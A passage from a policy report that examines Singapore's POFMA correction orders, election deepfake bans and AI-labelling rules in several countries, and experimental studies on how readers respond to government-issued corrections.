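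One of the eight appeals partly succeeded, which is 12.5% of appeals and less than 1% of the 113 correction directions. Neither percentage measures how often a corrected claim was true, because recipients choose which orders to contest. A small publisher may accept an order it thinks wrong because a lawsuit costs more than a notice. An independent review would also have to sample the orders that nobody challenged.

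### The Online Citizen

In the longest dispute in the record, the government escalated its corrections against The Online Citizen, which complied and continued to publish. On 25 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) counted 24 correction directions against the site and its affiliated pages over six years. It listed 20 as undisputed and said the site had challenged three in court. The remaining direction is probably the one from 23 March, only two days before the count. Another followed on 26 March, and MDDI (2026) put the total at 25 in a reply to Parliament on 8 April.

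The ministry's phrase "have not been disputed" means only that nobody took those orders to court. The site's published rebuttals show that it can comply with an order and still disagree with it.

Officials had also designated the site's web, Facebook and X pages as declared online locations in July 2023 and again in July 2025. The designation required the pages to carry warning notices and barred the operators from earning money through them. It did not close the pages, and according to the ministry, the site kept publishing falsehoods.

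The direction of 23 March concerned an article on the reappointment of Attorney-General Lucien Wong. Mothership's *Terry Xu & TOC publisher issued POFMA order over Attorney-General appointment article* (2026) sets out the three statements that the government judged false and its answers:

- The article claimed that Wong had not recused himself from the compulsory acquisition of 38 Oxley Road. The government replied that he had, and that Parliament had heard this in July 2017.
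- It claimed that the opposition MP Sylvia Lim was not permitted to ask follow-up questions in a debate on 2 March. The government replied that she was allowed to, within the debate's time limits.
- It claimed that the constitution makes attorneys-general retire at 60 without exception and that the prime minister had appointed Wong until 75. The government replied that the constitution allows later appointments and that the president makes them.

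The third claim is the easiest to settle because anyone can read the constitution. The first can be checked against the record, though a statement from 2017 alone can't show what Wong did in later years. The second depends partly on whether running out of time counts as being "not permitted" to speak. One notice covered all three, so a reader who saw only the notice would not learn that some of the corrections were better supported than others.

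The order came two weeks after the article. According to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026), the editor, Terry Xu, and his Taiwan-registered publisher had to post notices on the site, on its Facebook and Instagram pages, on another website, Heidoh, and in The Straits Times. This was the first time officials had used the Act's power to require a notice in print. The publisher had to pay for the quarter-page space, which cost S$10,400 according to CIVICUS Monitor. The order of 26 March required a second newspaper notice.

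MDDI argued that falsehoods spread offline to people who never saw the original, and that print would reach those people. It published no estimate of how many newspaper readers had already heard the claims, and many may have first heard them from the notice. The opposition MP Gerald Giam asked how the ministry would prevent the power from becoming a financial penalty. On 5 May 2026, MDDI referred him to its April answer, which explains why it chose print but does not discuss the cost.

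On 30 June the ministry announced that it would also list Heidoh and an alternate Online Citizen website as declared locations. CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026) reports the ministry's view that both sites had persistently carried falsehoods. The listing took effect the next day and runs until 30 June 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* entry on the case.

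### A trial for refusing

By the time Annamalai's case reached court, a correction notice would no longer have been useful. The Ministry of Home Affairs referred her for investigation on 31 October 2024, after repeated reminders. Prosecutors charged her almost eighteen months later. She contested the charge, and her trial opened on 7 October 2026, two years after the posts. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) calls it the first such trial. In *SINGAPORE* (2026), an interview CIVICUS Lens published a month later, her colleague Kirsten Han described the penalties as still potential, which suggests that the court had not yet reached a verdict.

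Kokila Annamalai objects to the order itself, which she called an overreach of ministerial authority, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore activist Kokila Annamalai charged under POFMA over refusal to comply* (2026). She told MalaysiaNow in *'Hands off my Facebook'* (2024) that she was more afraid of failing to stand up to bullying by people in power. To convict her, prosecutors have to show that she failed to comply with the order without a reasonable excuse, so a conviction would not be a finding that her posts were false.

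The prosecution is hard to justify as a way of informing readers, because within a week of the original direction the minister had ordered Meta and X to send them the correction. A conviction would protect the rule that speakers must post the notice themselves, and the incentive for future recipients of directions to obey it.

She was the second person to face charges under the Act. The first was Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, charged in March 2026 over four TikTok videos posted between 2023 and 2025. Three of his six charges were for communicating false statements, an offence separate from refusing a correction. CIVICUS Monitor reports that he had received several correction directions and a two-year conditional warning, and had posted the notice that officials required in 2025. Speakers who comply with a correction direction can evidently still be prosecuted.

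### AI-made content and the other laws

None of the POFMA orders described here was a response to AI-made content. The March 2026 direction comes closest, because Mothership calls Heidoh an "AI-driven" platform, but the government objected to statements in an Online Citizen article and did not suggest that AI had written it. The official count does not record how content was made, so it does not show whether ministers have ever used the Act on a synthetic post. In June 2024 two ministries told Goh that POFMA could deal with AI-made misinformation "under some conditions", but did not say what those conditions were.

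In October 2024, Parliament passed a narrower law, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, which applies from the formal start of an election until polls close. It bans online content that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, whether made with AI or older editing methods. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to remove or block such content. A platform that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

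Under this law, officials need to decide whether a candidate did what a recording shows, which is easier than deciding whether a criticism of the government is fair or accurate, as they do under POFMA. The candidate usually knows the answer and can ask for action by declaring that the content is fake. Candidates have a reason to disown genuine footage that embarrasses them, so making a knowingly false declaration is an offence. The ban does not apply outside election periods.

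In June 2026 the police ordered YouTube, Facebook and X to block 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, which suggested that Indians were overrunning Singapore. Officials used the Online Criminal Harms Act instead of a correction order. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) gives the legal ground as a suspected offence of promoting ill-will between racial groups. Officials therefore did not have to prove any statement false, and users received no correction.

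The ministry's account describes posts that selectively used real scenes: crowded streets in Little India, probably filmed on migrant workers' day off, and worshippers at a religious festival. Nothing in it indicates that AI generated the posts. A correction might have helped by explaining when the crowds were filmed, but it would have left the insults online.

The posts probably came from a China-based platform. The ministry saw deliberate efforts to spread them, but in July a minister told Parliament that there was no evidence of a campaign coordinated by a particular government or organisation. He also said that more AI-generated fakes were appearing in Singapore (Hamzah, 2026, *More fake content, including AI-generated material, has entered online space here*), but this remark was about the general trend and is not evidence about the 14 posts.

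The Online Safety Commission has had its own powers since 29 June 2026. It can order the removal of harmful content, block access for users in Singapore and, in some cases, require app stores to remove a platform, according to *Singapore rolls out tougher measures to tackle online harms* (Ng, 2026). Victims can also bring civil claims. For someone whose face appears in an abusive deepfake, removal is likely to be more useful than a notice that the video is false.

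Singapore's officials have several ways to act on synthetic media without deciding whether a claim about public affairs is true, and most of these lead to the content's removal. The argument that POFMA is mild because it leaves the original content visible applies to a shrinking share of the government's powers.

### Who should decide

The government still relies mainly on that argument. Spokespeople for the two ministries told Goh that a link to the facts beside the original lets a "discerning reader" decide, and that the courts have the final say on whether a minister issued a direction correctly. The law scholar Eugene Tan compares the correction direction to a right of reply, though the comparison is only partly apt because the critic has to publish the government's reply.

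Critics object mainly that ministers judge accusations against their own ministries before any court does. The opposition Workers' Party, whose MPs all voted against the bill in 2019, wants courts to approve directions based on their substance. Chong told Goh that a later government could exploit weak safeguards, though he said he was not necessarily describing present abuse.

Prior approval by a court would take time, which could matter a good deal in a fast-moving health scare. The delay would have mattered less in March 2026, when the government took two weeks to answer an article about the attorney-general. The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before a court does on a false rumour about a closed train station, but a weak one in slower disputes about their own conduct.

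### Why use is not effect

The ministries also told Goh that POFMA had played "an effective role in the upkeep of trust" in public institutions. They offered no measurement, and the number of orders can't serve as one because a rise or fall could have several causes. Orders fell from 65 in 2020 to 43 in 2023, perhaps because there were fewer falsehoods, but the pandemic had also receded, and officials may have sent more letters or critics may have become more cautious.

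The 25 directions issued to The Online Citizen have the same problem. They show that corrections did not stop the site from publishing claims that ministers judged false, but not whether its readers believed those claims less after seeing a notice, or whether the site would have published more such claims without the corrections.

In Soon's survey of about 2,000 people on the 2020 election, 39% were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online, 20% disagreed and 41% took neither side. Respondents could judge what they had noticed, but they could not know what the same election would have been like without the law. Their opinions are therefore not a substitute for evidence of the law's effect.

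The record is least informative about people who never receive an order. Alton Chua, an information scholar at Nanyang Technological University, thinks the government has used the Act in a calibrated way and recalls its assurance that it would not target academics. He told Goh that he could not tell whether officials had spared academics or academics had censored themselves, either of which would result in the same small number of orders.

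## Election deepfake bans and labelling rules in other countries

South Korea's National Election Commission sent platforms more than 21,000 requests to delete deepfake posts between early 2024 and late May 2026. Singapore's ministers issued 190 correction orders in almost seven years. One reason for the gap is that the Korean commission can act against a realistic synthetic image, recording or video used to campaign without deciding whether the post is false.

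That makes the ban easier to apply than a correction law, but the ban can also cover material that misleads nobody. Labelling duties are milder and mostly in force all year, but they work only if someone applies the label.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea bans making, editing or distributing realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election, even if it is labelled. Before then, the material is legal if it is clearly marked as AI-generated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the 90-day period began on 5 March. An official guide to election law, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), defines campaigning as any act meant to get someone elected or prevent their election, but excludes simply expressing an opinion.

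South Korean lawmakers first considered a measure milder than a ban. In the 2022 presidential race, the People Power Party had used an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, to answer voters' questions, and the videos were popular with people in their twenties and thirties. A few months later, when Yoon was president, some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of him to fake his endorsement. The National Election Commission could do little because the law contained no penalty.

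When a South Korean parliamentary committee considered election deepfakes in November 2023, it first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and could be widely abused, and the committee moved towards a blanket ban. But a ban also requires a definition, because officials still have to decide which videos are realistic enough to be covered.

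The commission made 388 removal requests in the 2024 parliamentary election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election. For the 2026 local elections, it had made 8,832 by 20 May. Digital Today reported 9,956 by 25 May, and Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reported 10,319 by 27 May, a week before polling day. If the commission continued to make about 180 requests a day, as it did between those two reports, the total passed 11,500 by polling day.

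The law requires platforms to act on a request without delay. The counts cover requests, so they don't show how many posts the platforms deleted, how quickly they did so, or how many people had already watched them.

Very few removal requests led to action against a person. By 20 May the commission had issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and asked for one investigation, about one action for every 250 requests. One person can be responsible for many posts, so the share of makers who faced action was probably higher.

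The early cases involved people who were easy to find. In December 2025 a local branch of the commission fined two people 5 million won each, about $3,400, for breaking the labelling rule. The commission described this as the first enforcement case under the deepfake provisions (MLex, 2025). In February 2026 the commission reported Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become mayor of a district in Ulsan, to the police. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-made anchor announced that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. He later withdrew.

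Korea JoongAng Daily calls the complaint against Park the first report to the police under the same provisions. Neither "first" fits easily with the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, which says the commission acted against three people during the 2025 presidential campaign. Perhaps the later cases were firsts only for the 2026 election.

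Police figures came out in December 2026, after the six-month limit on prosecuting most election offences had expired. *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026) reports that police investigated 87 people over illegal deepfake campaigning in the local elections and referred 26 to prosecutors. In the 2025 presidential election, they investigated 26 people and referred three. The 2026 referral rate of 30% is close to the 32% for all election suspects, so deepfake cases don't seem to have been unusually hard to build once police had a suspect, although a referral does not mean a conviction.

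### Why removals rise

Removal requests rose 27-fold between the 2024 and 2025 elections, but this does not show that deepfakes increased as much, because officials may have found a larger share of them. For example, if 10,000 deepfakes circulate in one election and officials find 4%, they can request 400 removals. If 20,000 circulate in the next election and officials with better tools find half, they can request 10,000. Requests would then have risen 25-fold while the number of deepfakes only doubled.

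Election deepfakes probably did become more common in 2026. The security company Surfshark counted 27% more reported election deepfakes worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, or about 69% more per month (김, 2026, *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가…한국, 누적 사례 세계 3위*). The count depends on which countries held elections and how hard journalists looked for deepfakes.

Other databases give very different totals. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales in Australia, cites a count of 453 political deepfake incidents worldwide in 2025 by the company Resemble AI. The Korean commission alone made 10,510 removal requests for one election that year. The most likely explanation is that Resemble AI counts incidents while the commission counts posts, and a single incident can produce hundreds of posts. A widely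 copied clip could therefore raise the Korean total even if people made no more clips than before.

Korean officials were also searching harder for deepfakes. Since December 2025 the commission has had a team of 440 people for false information and defamation. It uses Aegis, a detection program from the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. One official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depend on the program because they can't tell many videos from real footage by eye. The government also decided to use a newly developed detection model starting with the June elections, according to the daily newspaper 경향신문. The prime minister held the usual pre-election meeting of ministers more than a month early because of AI-made fake news, according to a government release, 법무부's *정부, 투명하고 공정한 선거관리 총력 지원* (2026).

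The police figures depend even more on how much effort police put in. Removal requests were similar in 2025 and 2026, but the number of people under investigation for deepfakes more than tripled. In 2026 police handled all election crime themselves for the first time and assigned 2,096 officers to it. Their investigations of all kinds were double the total for the previous local elections.

A change in the rule can affect removal counts just as a change in effort can. In 2022 the commission had almost no power over deepfakes, so its removal count would have been close to zero however many there were. Counts also depend on the length of the campaign. South Korea held the 2025 presidential election only 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. If the commission counted from that date, it made about 175 requests a day. If its 2026 count began with the ban on 5 March,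 the average by 27 May was 123 a day. The daily rate may therefore have fallen, although newspapers reported a surge and the 2026 elections had far more candidates to imitate.

The commission could tell these explanations apart by saving a random sample of public posts from each election and checking them all with the same version of its detector and the same rule. This sample still wouldn't cover group chats on messaging apps such as KakaoTalk, where officials admit they have trouble finding deepfakes.

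### Brazil's ban, and a new one in Australia

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes the campaign rules and judges disputes under them. Its Resolution 23.732 of 2024 forbids synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban covers living, dead and fictional people, and applies even if the person agreed. Campaigns can use other synthetic material, but they must state prominently that it is synthetic and what technology they used. Before the October 2026 general election, the court added a blackout on new AI-made content showing candidates, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

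A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose their registration or, if they have already won, their seat. This is a much greater threat to a campaign than a 5 million won fine, but it does little to deter anonymous supporters, who are not running for office.

Electoral judges enforce the ban, often after a complaint from a rival campaign, and can order platforms to remove content. For falsehoods about the voting process itself, a 2022 resolution gives platforms two hours to comply, or one hour around polling day. A judge has to identify the offending material and give reasons, which is a stronger check than the Korean commission faces when it sends a request. Enforcement through the courts also makes Brazilian figures harder to compare with Korean ones, because the number of rulings rises when more candidates go to court, while the Korean count rises when officials search more.

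In March 2026, New South Wales banned publishing deepfakes during election periods. Roth and Gotsis expect the state's 2027 election to be the first chance to see how officials apply the ban. South Australia had already passed its own law.

### Duties to label

Japan's labelling rules will cover only election material, while those in India, China and the European Union apply outside elections. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which is in charge of elections, outlines the law in *公職選挙法及び特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律の一部を改正する法律 概要*.

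| Rule | Applies from | Who must label or mark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and the users who post | Visible labels on output for users who ask for none and accept responsibility |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | AI tools and large platforms, which must also ask uploaders | Text, and routine editing in good faith |
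| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Makers of AI generators, and those who publish deepfakes professionally | Private, non-professional use |
| Japan's election law | 1 March 2027 | Anyone distributing AI-made images or video in online election material | Minor edits, and illustration or animation that nobody would mistake for real footage |

China's measures require two kinds of label, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader says that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a metadata label nor a statement from the uploader, but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated material. The Cyberspace Administration enforces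 the measures together with other ministries.

These grades convey uncertainty, which a plain "AI-generated" label does not. But the lowest grade relies only on the platform's own detection, so an error could put an official-looking label on genuine footage, suggesting that it may be AI-generated.

India's rules require large platforms to get a declaration from each uploader and check it by technical means. They also shorten the deadlines for taking down unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to act on an order from a court or the government, and two hours to act on complaints about intimate images or impersonation. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its immunity from liability for users' posts. The short deadline and the threat of liability give platforms good reason to remove content before examining the order.

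Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in the output. Anyone who publishes deepfakes professionally must disclose them to viewers, at the latest when someone first sees the content. The disclosure duty and the marking duty for newly released generators have both applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. Publishers of plainly artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose deepfakes, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the work. National authorities enforce these duties. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun has no duty under Article 50, although the generator's mark should still be in the file.

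### How much AI content carries a label

Audits of posts suggest that many AI labels never appear. Reporters at Indicator, a publication about online deception, uploaded hundreds of AI-generated images and videos to five platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms left most of them unlabelled. The test is a good one because the reporters knew which files were synthetic, which outside observers usually don't. However, it measured whether companies kept their labelling commitments, so a missing label isn't necessarily a breach of any law.

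In one case that reached the Oversight Board, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, and Meta did not label it. Meta could apply its ordinary AI label automatically only to still images, by reading their metadata. For videos, it relied on uploaders to disclose that they had used AI, and this page did not. Meta also had a stronger label for content likely to deceive people on an important matter, but only its in-house policy teams could apply it, and nobody had sent them the video.

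Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's software didn't rank it high enough for human review. A misinformation classifier queued it for outside fact-checkers the day it went up, but they had too much to check and never reviewed it. Meta's policy teams looked at it only after the Board took the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board held that the video should have had the stronger label and that Meta's methods were neither robust nor comprehensive enough for a crisis. It was also concerned by reports that Meta labelled only some of the content from its own AI tools.

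Part of the Board's remedy is for Meta to apply the stronger labels far more often, with help from automated systems. The Haifa video would have been labelled if those systems had recognised it. If a producer strips out the metadata and doesn't disclose that a video is synthetic, the platform would still have to rely on a detector.

Campaigns often leave out disclosures too. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 videos from the US midterm campaigns made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). This figure does not measure how often campaigns broke the law, because disclosure laws vary between states and some of the videos used AI only in place of stock footage. The true share may also be higher than 70%,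 because convincing AI videos with no disclosure may never enter the sample.

### Makers, views and lawful content

Bans work best against makers who can be identified and have something to lose. Park was a would-be candidate posting about himself. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026), another AI-written entry, reports that police investigated allegations that a campaign in the race for governor of South Gyeongsang had made deepfakes to defame an opponent, and that public officials were suspected of taking part. That allegation is also a reason not to let anyone who answers to a candidate enforce the bans.

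These rules are harder to enforce against anonymous makers. In May 2026, an image spread showing a man from behind, wearing a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and carrying shopping through a market. He looked like the party's leader, Cho Kuk, who was standing in a by-election. The image turned out to be AI-generated, and Cho's campaign denied making it. Removing the image would not have identified its maker.

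Labelling duties on AI tools avoid this problem in principle, because the tool marks the file before its maker can post it. But they work only if the maker uses a compliant tool and leaves the mark in place. Meta eventually shut down the page behind the Haifa video by disabling three accounts for faking engagement and being inauthentic. This did not require deciding whether the video was synthetic, but Meta investigated the accounts only when the Board asked about them.

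A label from the tool is also the only one of these measures sure to appear before the first view. Removal always comes later, though the deadline makes a large difference. If a Facebook post's engagement halves every nine hours and the removal order arrives the moment it goes up, removal at India's old 36-hour deadline would prevent 6% of the engagement. Removal at the new three-hour deadline would prevent 79%. For a tweet with a half-life of 79.5 minutes, removal at three hours would prevent 21%.

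Real orders never arrive that early. In India, the deadline runs from when the platform receives the order, after officials have found the post and decided that it is unlawful. Thousands of people had seen the image of Cho before it emerged that AI had made it. In South Korea, copies may also remain in private chats even after a quick deletion.

A broader ban can catch more harmless content. Roth and Gotsis cite a study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, 78% of which did not rely on deception. For instance, some showed politicians in obviously fictional scenes, and others were clearly marked as AI-generated. The Korean ban covers only realistic material, so it would miss many of the fictional scenes. But it would catch a realistic clip even if it was clearly marked, and it would now catch a party's avatar of its own candidate, like the one that answered voters'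 questions in 2022. Korean officials say people often ask why the commission is interfering with posts they made as fans.

Singapore's election ban is narrower, because it applies only if the candidate didn't say or do what the content shows. Brazil's ban applies even with consent. Japan's labelling duty excludes cartoons, and the EU gives satire a lighter labelling duty instead of an exemption. Of these approaches, the lighter label harms satire the least, because a joke can still be funny with a small disclosure, while a ban removes it in the week when people would have found it funny.

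Synthetic media that depicts real events poses a separate problem. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated, but the attack was real. Removing the video as false would have suggested to some viewers that the attack never happened.

Genuine recordings can also be mislabelled as deepfakes. In April 2026, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a research project, listed 2,201 deepfakes and 13 real items that somebody had falsely called deepfakes. For another 135 items, it was unclear whether they were deepfakes or the product of simpler editing. The Korean commission had to make the same kind of judgement about 200 times a day in late May. It has a detector, but it is not required to hear from the person who posted the content before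 deciding.

When the commission wrongly requests a deletion, the courts can take years to correct it. On 13 April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, its Daejeon office told the operator of an online community for women to delete three posts, on the grounds that they insulted a sex in connection with a party or candidate. None involved deepfakes. One urged readers to vote for right-wing parties, another attacked journalists for singling out the criminal records of two women candidates, and the third raged at an unknown man who had thrown a stone at a party member helping a candidate's campaign. An appeal court upheld the request. The Supreme Court overturned that decision on 11 December 2025, more than five and a half years after the election. In 대법원's *정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), it found unanimously that none of the posts broke the rule and sent the case back to the lower court.

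## Experiments on corrections that come from a government

A government often knows more about a disputed claim than anyone else, but it may also have an interest in the answer. Researchers can test which matters more to readers by showing them the same correction attributed to different sources. Attributing corrections to the government made them more believable in a Chinese experiment and less persuasive in two Singaporean ones. This difference may have more to do with the subject of the claims than with the country.

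### The same correction under different names

*Correcting Science Misinformation in an Authoritarian Country* (Yu, Shen and Min, 2022) reports a March 2020 experiment with 3,000 Chinese internet users. Participants read a false post about the dangers of genetically modified crops or 5G signals, immediately followed by a correction from one of six sources: the State Council (China's cabinet), a newspaper, a popular science site, a scientist, a comedian or an unknown user. They then rated how believable the correction was from 1 to 5. The State Council's version scored 3.51, and the other five scored between 3.18 and 3.26.

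That advantage is small next to the effect of people's existing views. Supporters of the technology rated the correction at 3.84 and opponents at 2.85. The source made no clear difference to this gap, but the study had only 252 opponents, about 42 for each source, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Yu and colleagues also did not measure belief in the false post, and a reader could find the State Council more believable than a comedian and still avoid genetically modified food.

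*In Punishment We Trust* (Chen and Lu, 2024) found no such advantage for local officials. In the experiment, 493 people in China each rated the credibility of eight mock posts denying a rumour about new COVID-19 cases in the city of Lanzhou. On a 7-point scale, posts from the local government and from local media scored within 0.06 points of each other. The content of the post mattered more. Details about the rumour raised credibility by 0.25 points, evidence against it by 0.30, and news of a punishment for spreading it by 0.54.

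A punishment is weak evidence about the number of COVID-19 cases, yet mentioning one added almost twice as much credibility as giving actual evidence did. Readers may assume that police check the facts before they punish anyone. That assumption is risky in China, where police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for an accurate early warning about the virus. Participants may also have been reluctant to say in a survey that they doubted the police. Either way, officials can make a denial more convincing without making it more accurate. Of 2,938 debunking posts that Chen and Lu collected from the social network Weibo, 19% mentioned punishment and 55% gave no evidence.

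*Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024) tested whether people in Singapore act on a fact-checking verdict, as well as how much they trust its source. Each of 527 residents judged 16 headlines in a mock WhatsApp chat. Every headline carried a TRUE or FALSE label attributed to the government's Gov.sg website, The Straits Times, an AI system or no named source. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong.

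People who ignored the labels would therefore have agreed with them 50% of the time, but participants agreed with the government's labels 58% of the time. If the headlines with TRUE and FALSE labels were otherwise equally plausible, switching a government label from FALSE to TRUE raised the share of people who judged a headline true by 16 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each source.

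| Named fact-checker | Reported trust, out of 7 | Answers that agreed with the label | Effect of switching the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 58% | 16 points |
| The Straits Times | 5.01 | 61% | 22 points |
| AI system | 4.51 | 68% | 36 points |
| None | Not asked | 61% | 22 points |

People said they trusted the government most and the AI system least, but they followed the AI system's labels most and the government's least. A label in the government's name was slightly less persuasive than an anonymous one. Lim suggests that people discount a fact-checker that judges its own conduct. The headlines came from the government's fact-checking site, and many were about the government, including one that it had proposed a population of 10 million and one that the law offers a remedy for abuse of POFMA powers. General trust in a government may therefore be a poor guide to how people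 receive its answers to accusations.

The choice of headlines could also explain why participants resisted wrong labels from the government more than wrong labels from the AI system. Some would have known the government's real position and recognised a wrong government label as a fake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants judged headlines less accurately when correct labels came under the government's name than when they came under the AI system's.

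The AI system influenced people but did not make them more accurate overall, because they also followed its wrong labels. Across all sources, people agreed with 71% of the correct labels and 53% of the wrong ones.

Goh (2021, *Partisan or party-shun?*), a master's student at Nanyang Technological University, showed 200 people two mock Facebook posts containing fake news. Each post came with a fact-check from either the government or an apparently independent source. Participants found the government's fact-checks less credible and, as a result, less believable. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Lim's.

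In the Chinese experiment on crops and 5G, the false posts attacked a technology and did not accuse the State Council, whereas many of Lim's headlines concerned the government's own conduct. This may be why the results differed, and an experiment could test it by showing both kinds of claim to the same people.

### Denials that turn out to be wrong

In *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, Chengli Wang and Haifeng Huang tested an official denial of a rumour that later proved true. One group in their Chinese survey read the rumour, which was about a car-registration policy, another read the government's denial, and a third learned that the rumour was true. People who read the denial believed the rumour less than people who read only the rumour, so the denial left them further from the truth.

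The group that learned the outcome believed the denial less and was slightly less satisfied with the government's handling of car registration. Three weeks later, Wang and Huang showed these people a new rumour and a new denial. The returning participants were much less likely than new recruits to believe the new denial, according to Big Think's *Study*, a news summary of the research. Three weeks is a long time for such an effect to last, since the influence of a political advert tends to fade within days. However, people who return for a second survey may differ from new recruits in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

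A false denial damages a government's credibility only if people find out that it was false. Wang and Huang note that authoritarian governments get away with more false denials because they face few independent journalists and fact-checkers. A correction law could have a similar effect in a freer country. If the people best placed to expose a minister's mistakes are also the ones who receive correction orders, they may stay silent for fear of another order, leaving the minister's credibility intact.

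### A survey with no comparison group

*How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (RSIS, 2024) gives the most direct figures on belief in POFMA corrections. Researchers at a national security centre within RSIS surveyed 1,004 people in 2023 and presented them with ten real cases. In each case, more than 80% of respondents said they believed the official clarification rather than the original post. More than half agreed that POFMA was effective at preventing the spread of falsehoods, and slightly more than a third agreed that it stopped people from creating them. The researchers concluded that the law is "fit for purpose".

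The 80% figure can't support that conclusion because it doesn't show what people would have believed without the clarification. Suppose 82% of respondents side with the clarification in one case. That result could mean the clarification raised doubt about the post by four percentage points, if 78% would have doubted it anyway, or lowered doubt by eight points, if 90% would have.

The researchers could have measured the effect by randomly assigning half of the respondents to see only the post and the other half to see both the post and the clarification. With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would have been about five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect anything except a small effect. A third group could have read the same clarification without the government's name, which would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect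 of its source.

Respondents also knew which account was official. Some may have given the answer they thought a national security centre wanted, and others may have recognised the clarification as the expected answer. Followers of the critics whom ministers correct might have answered differently from the sample as a whole.

The researchers treat the remaining respondents as a "not insignificant segment" of the population who are susceptible to falsehoods. This assumes that all ten clarifications were right. If one of them was wrong or misleading, the people who doubted it were better informed than the majority.

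### Distrust and party loyalty

*When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, run in 2022 with about 1,000 people in each of 16 European countries. Participants read an invented article in which a radical right party claimed that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020, when they had actually fallen slightly. Some then read a fact-check from either their national public broadcaster or an invented independent organisation called EuroFacts. Everyone then estimated, on a 5-point scale, whether requests had gone up or down.

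The fact-checks moved people's answers 1.29 points towards the right one. They worked in every country, and the public broadcaster's did about as well on average as those from EuroFacts, an independent checker. The researchers' estimates imply that, among people with no trust in the broadcaster, its fact-check moved answers by 1.03 points and EuroFacts's by 1.21, so the broadcaster's effect was about 15% smaller. Among people with complete trust in the broadcaster, the figures were 1.46 and 1.38.

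This result is encouraging for official correctors, but the fact-check came from a public broadcaster that nobody had accused of wrongdoing, not from a ministry. It also cited figures that readers could check, from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Participants answered right after reading the correct figure, so their answers may partly reflect memory of it rather than a belief that would last a month.

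Bauer and Wilson (2022), in *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, used a real rumour and a real government denial. In December 2019 they recruited 561 people in Taiwan. A third read a claim that President Tsai Ing-wen's government was considering leasing Taiping Island to the United States as a military outpost. Another third read the claim followed by the Foreign Ministry's statement that the story was fabricated. The rest read neither.

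On a 7-point scale, the denial lowered the rumour's credibility by 0.30 points, which was not statistically significant. Credibility fell by 1.13 points among supporters of the opposition Pan-Blue parties but did not clearly change among supporters of the governing Pan-Green camp. This is somewhat surprising, because opposition supporters have more reason to distrust a ministry. Government supporters may have already doubted the rumour and so had less room to change. The groups were small, so the true difference between them could be much smaller.

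The denial also shifted political opinion. Compared with people who read only the rumour, those who also read the denial rated the governing party 0.37 points higher and the main opposition party, which had links to the politician who posted the rumour, 0.34 points lower. Support for Taiwanese independence rose by 0.36 points on a 6-point scale, and only this result remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. If the changes in party approval are real, a government can gain politically from denying a rumour, which gives it a reason to issue denials when the facts are uncertain.

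### What remains after a correction

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, describe two explanations for the continued influence effect, in which a falsehood still influences people after it has been corrected. People like to have a cause for an event, so they may keep a false one if the correction offers no alternative. Or the familiar false claim may come to mind when the correction does not. Both explanations suggest that a notice should include what did happen as well as what did not.

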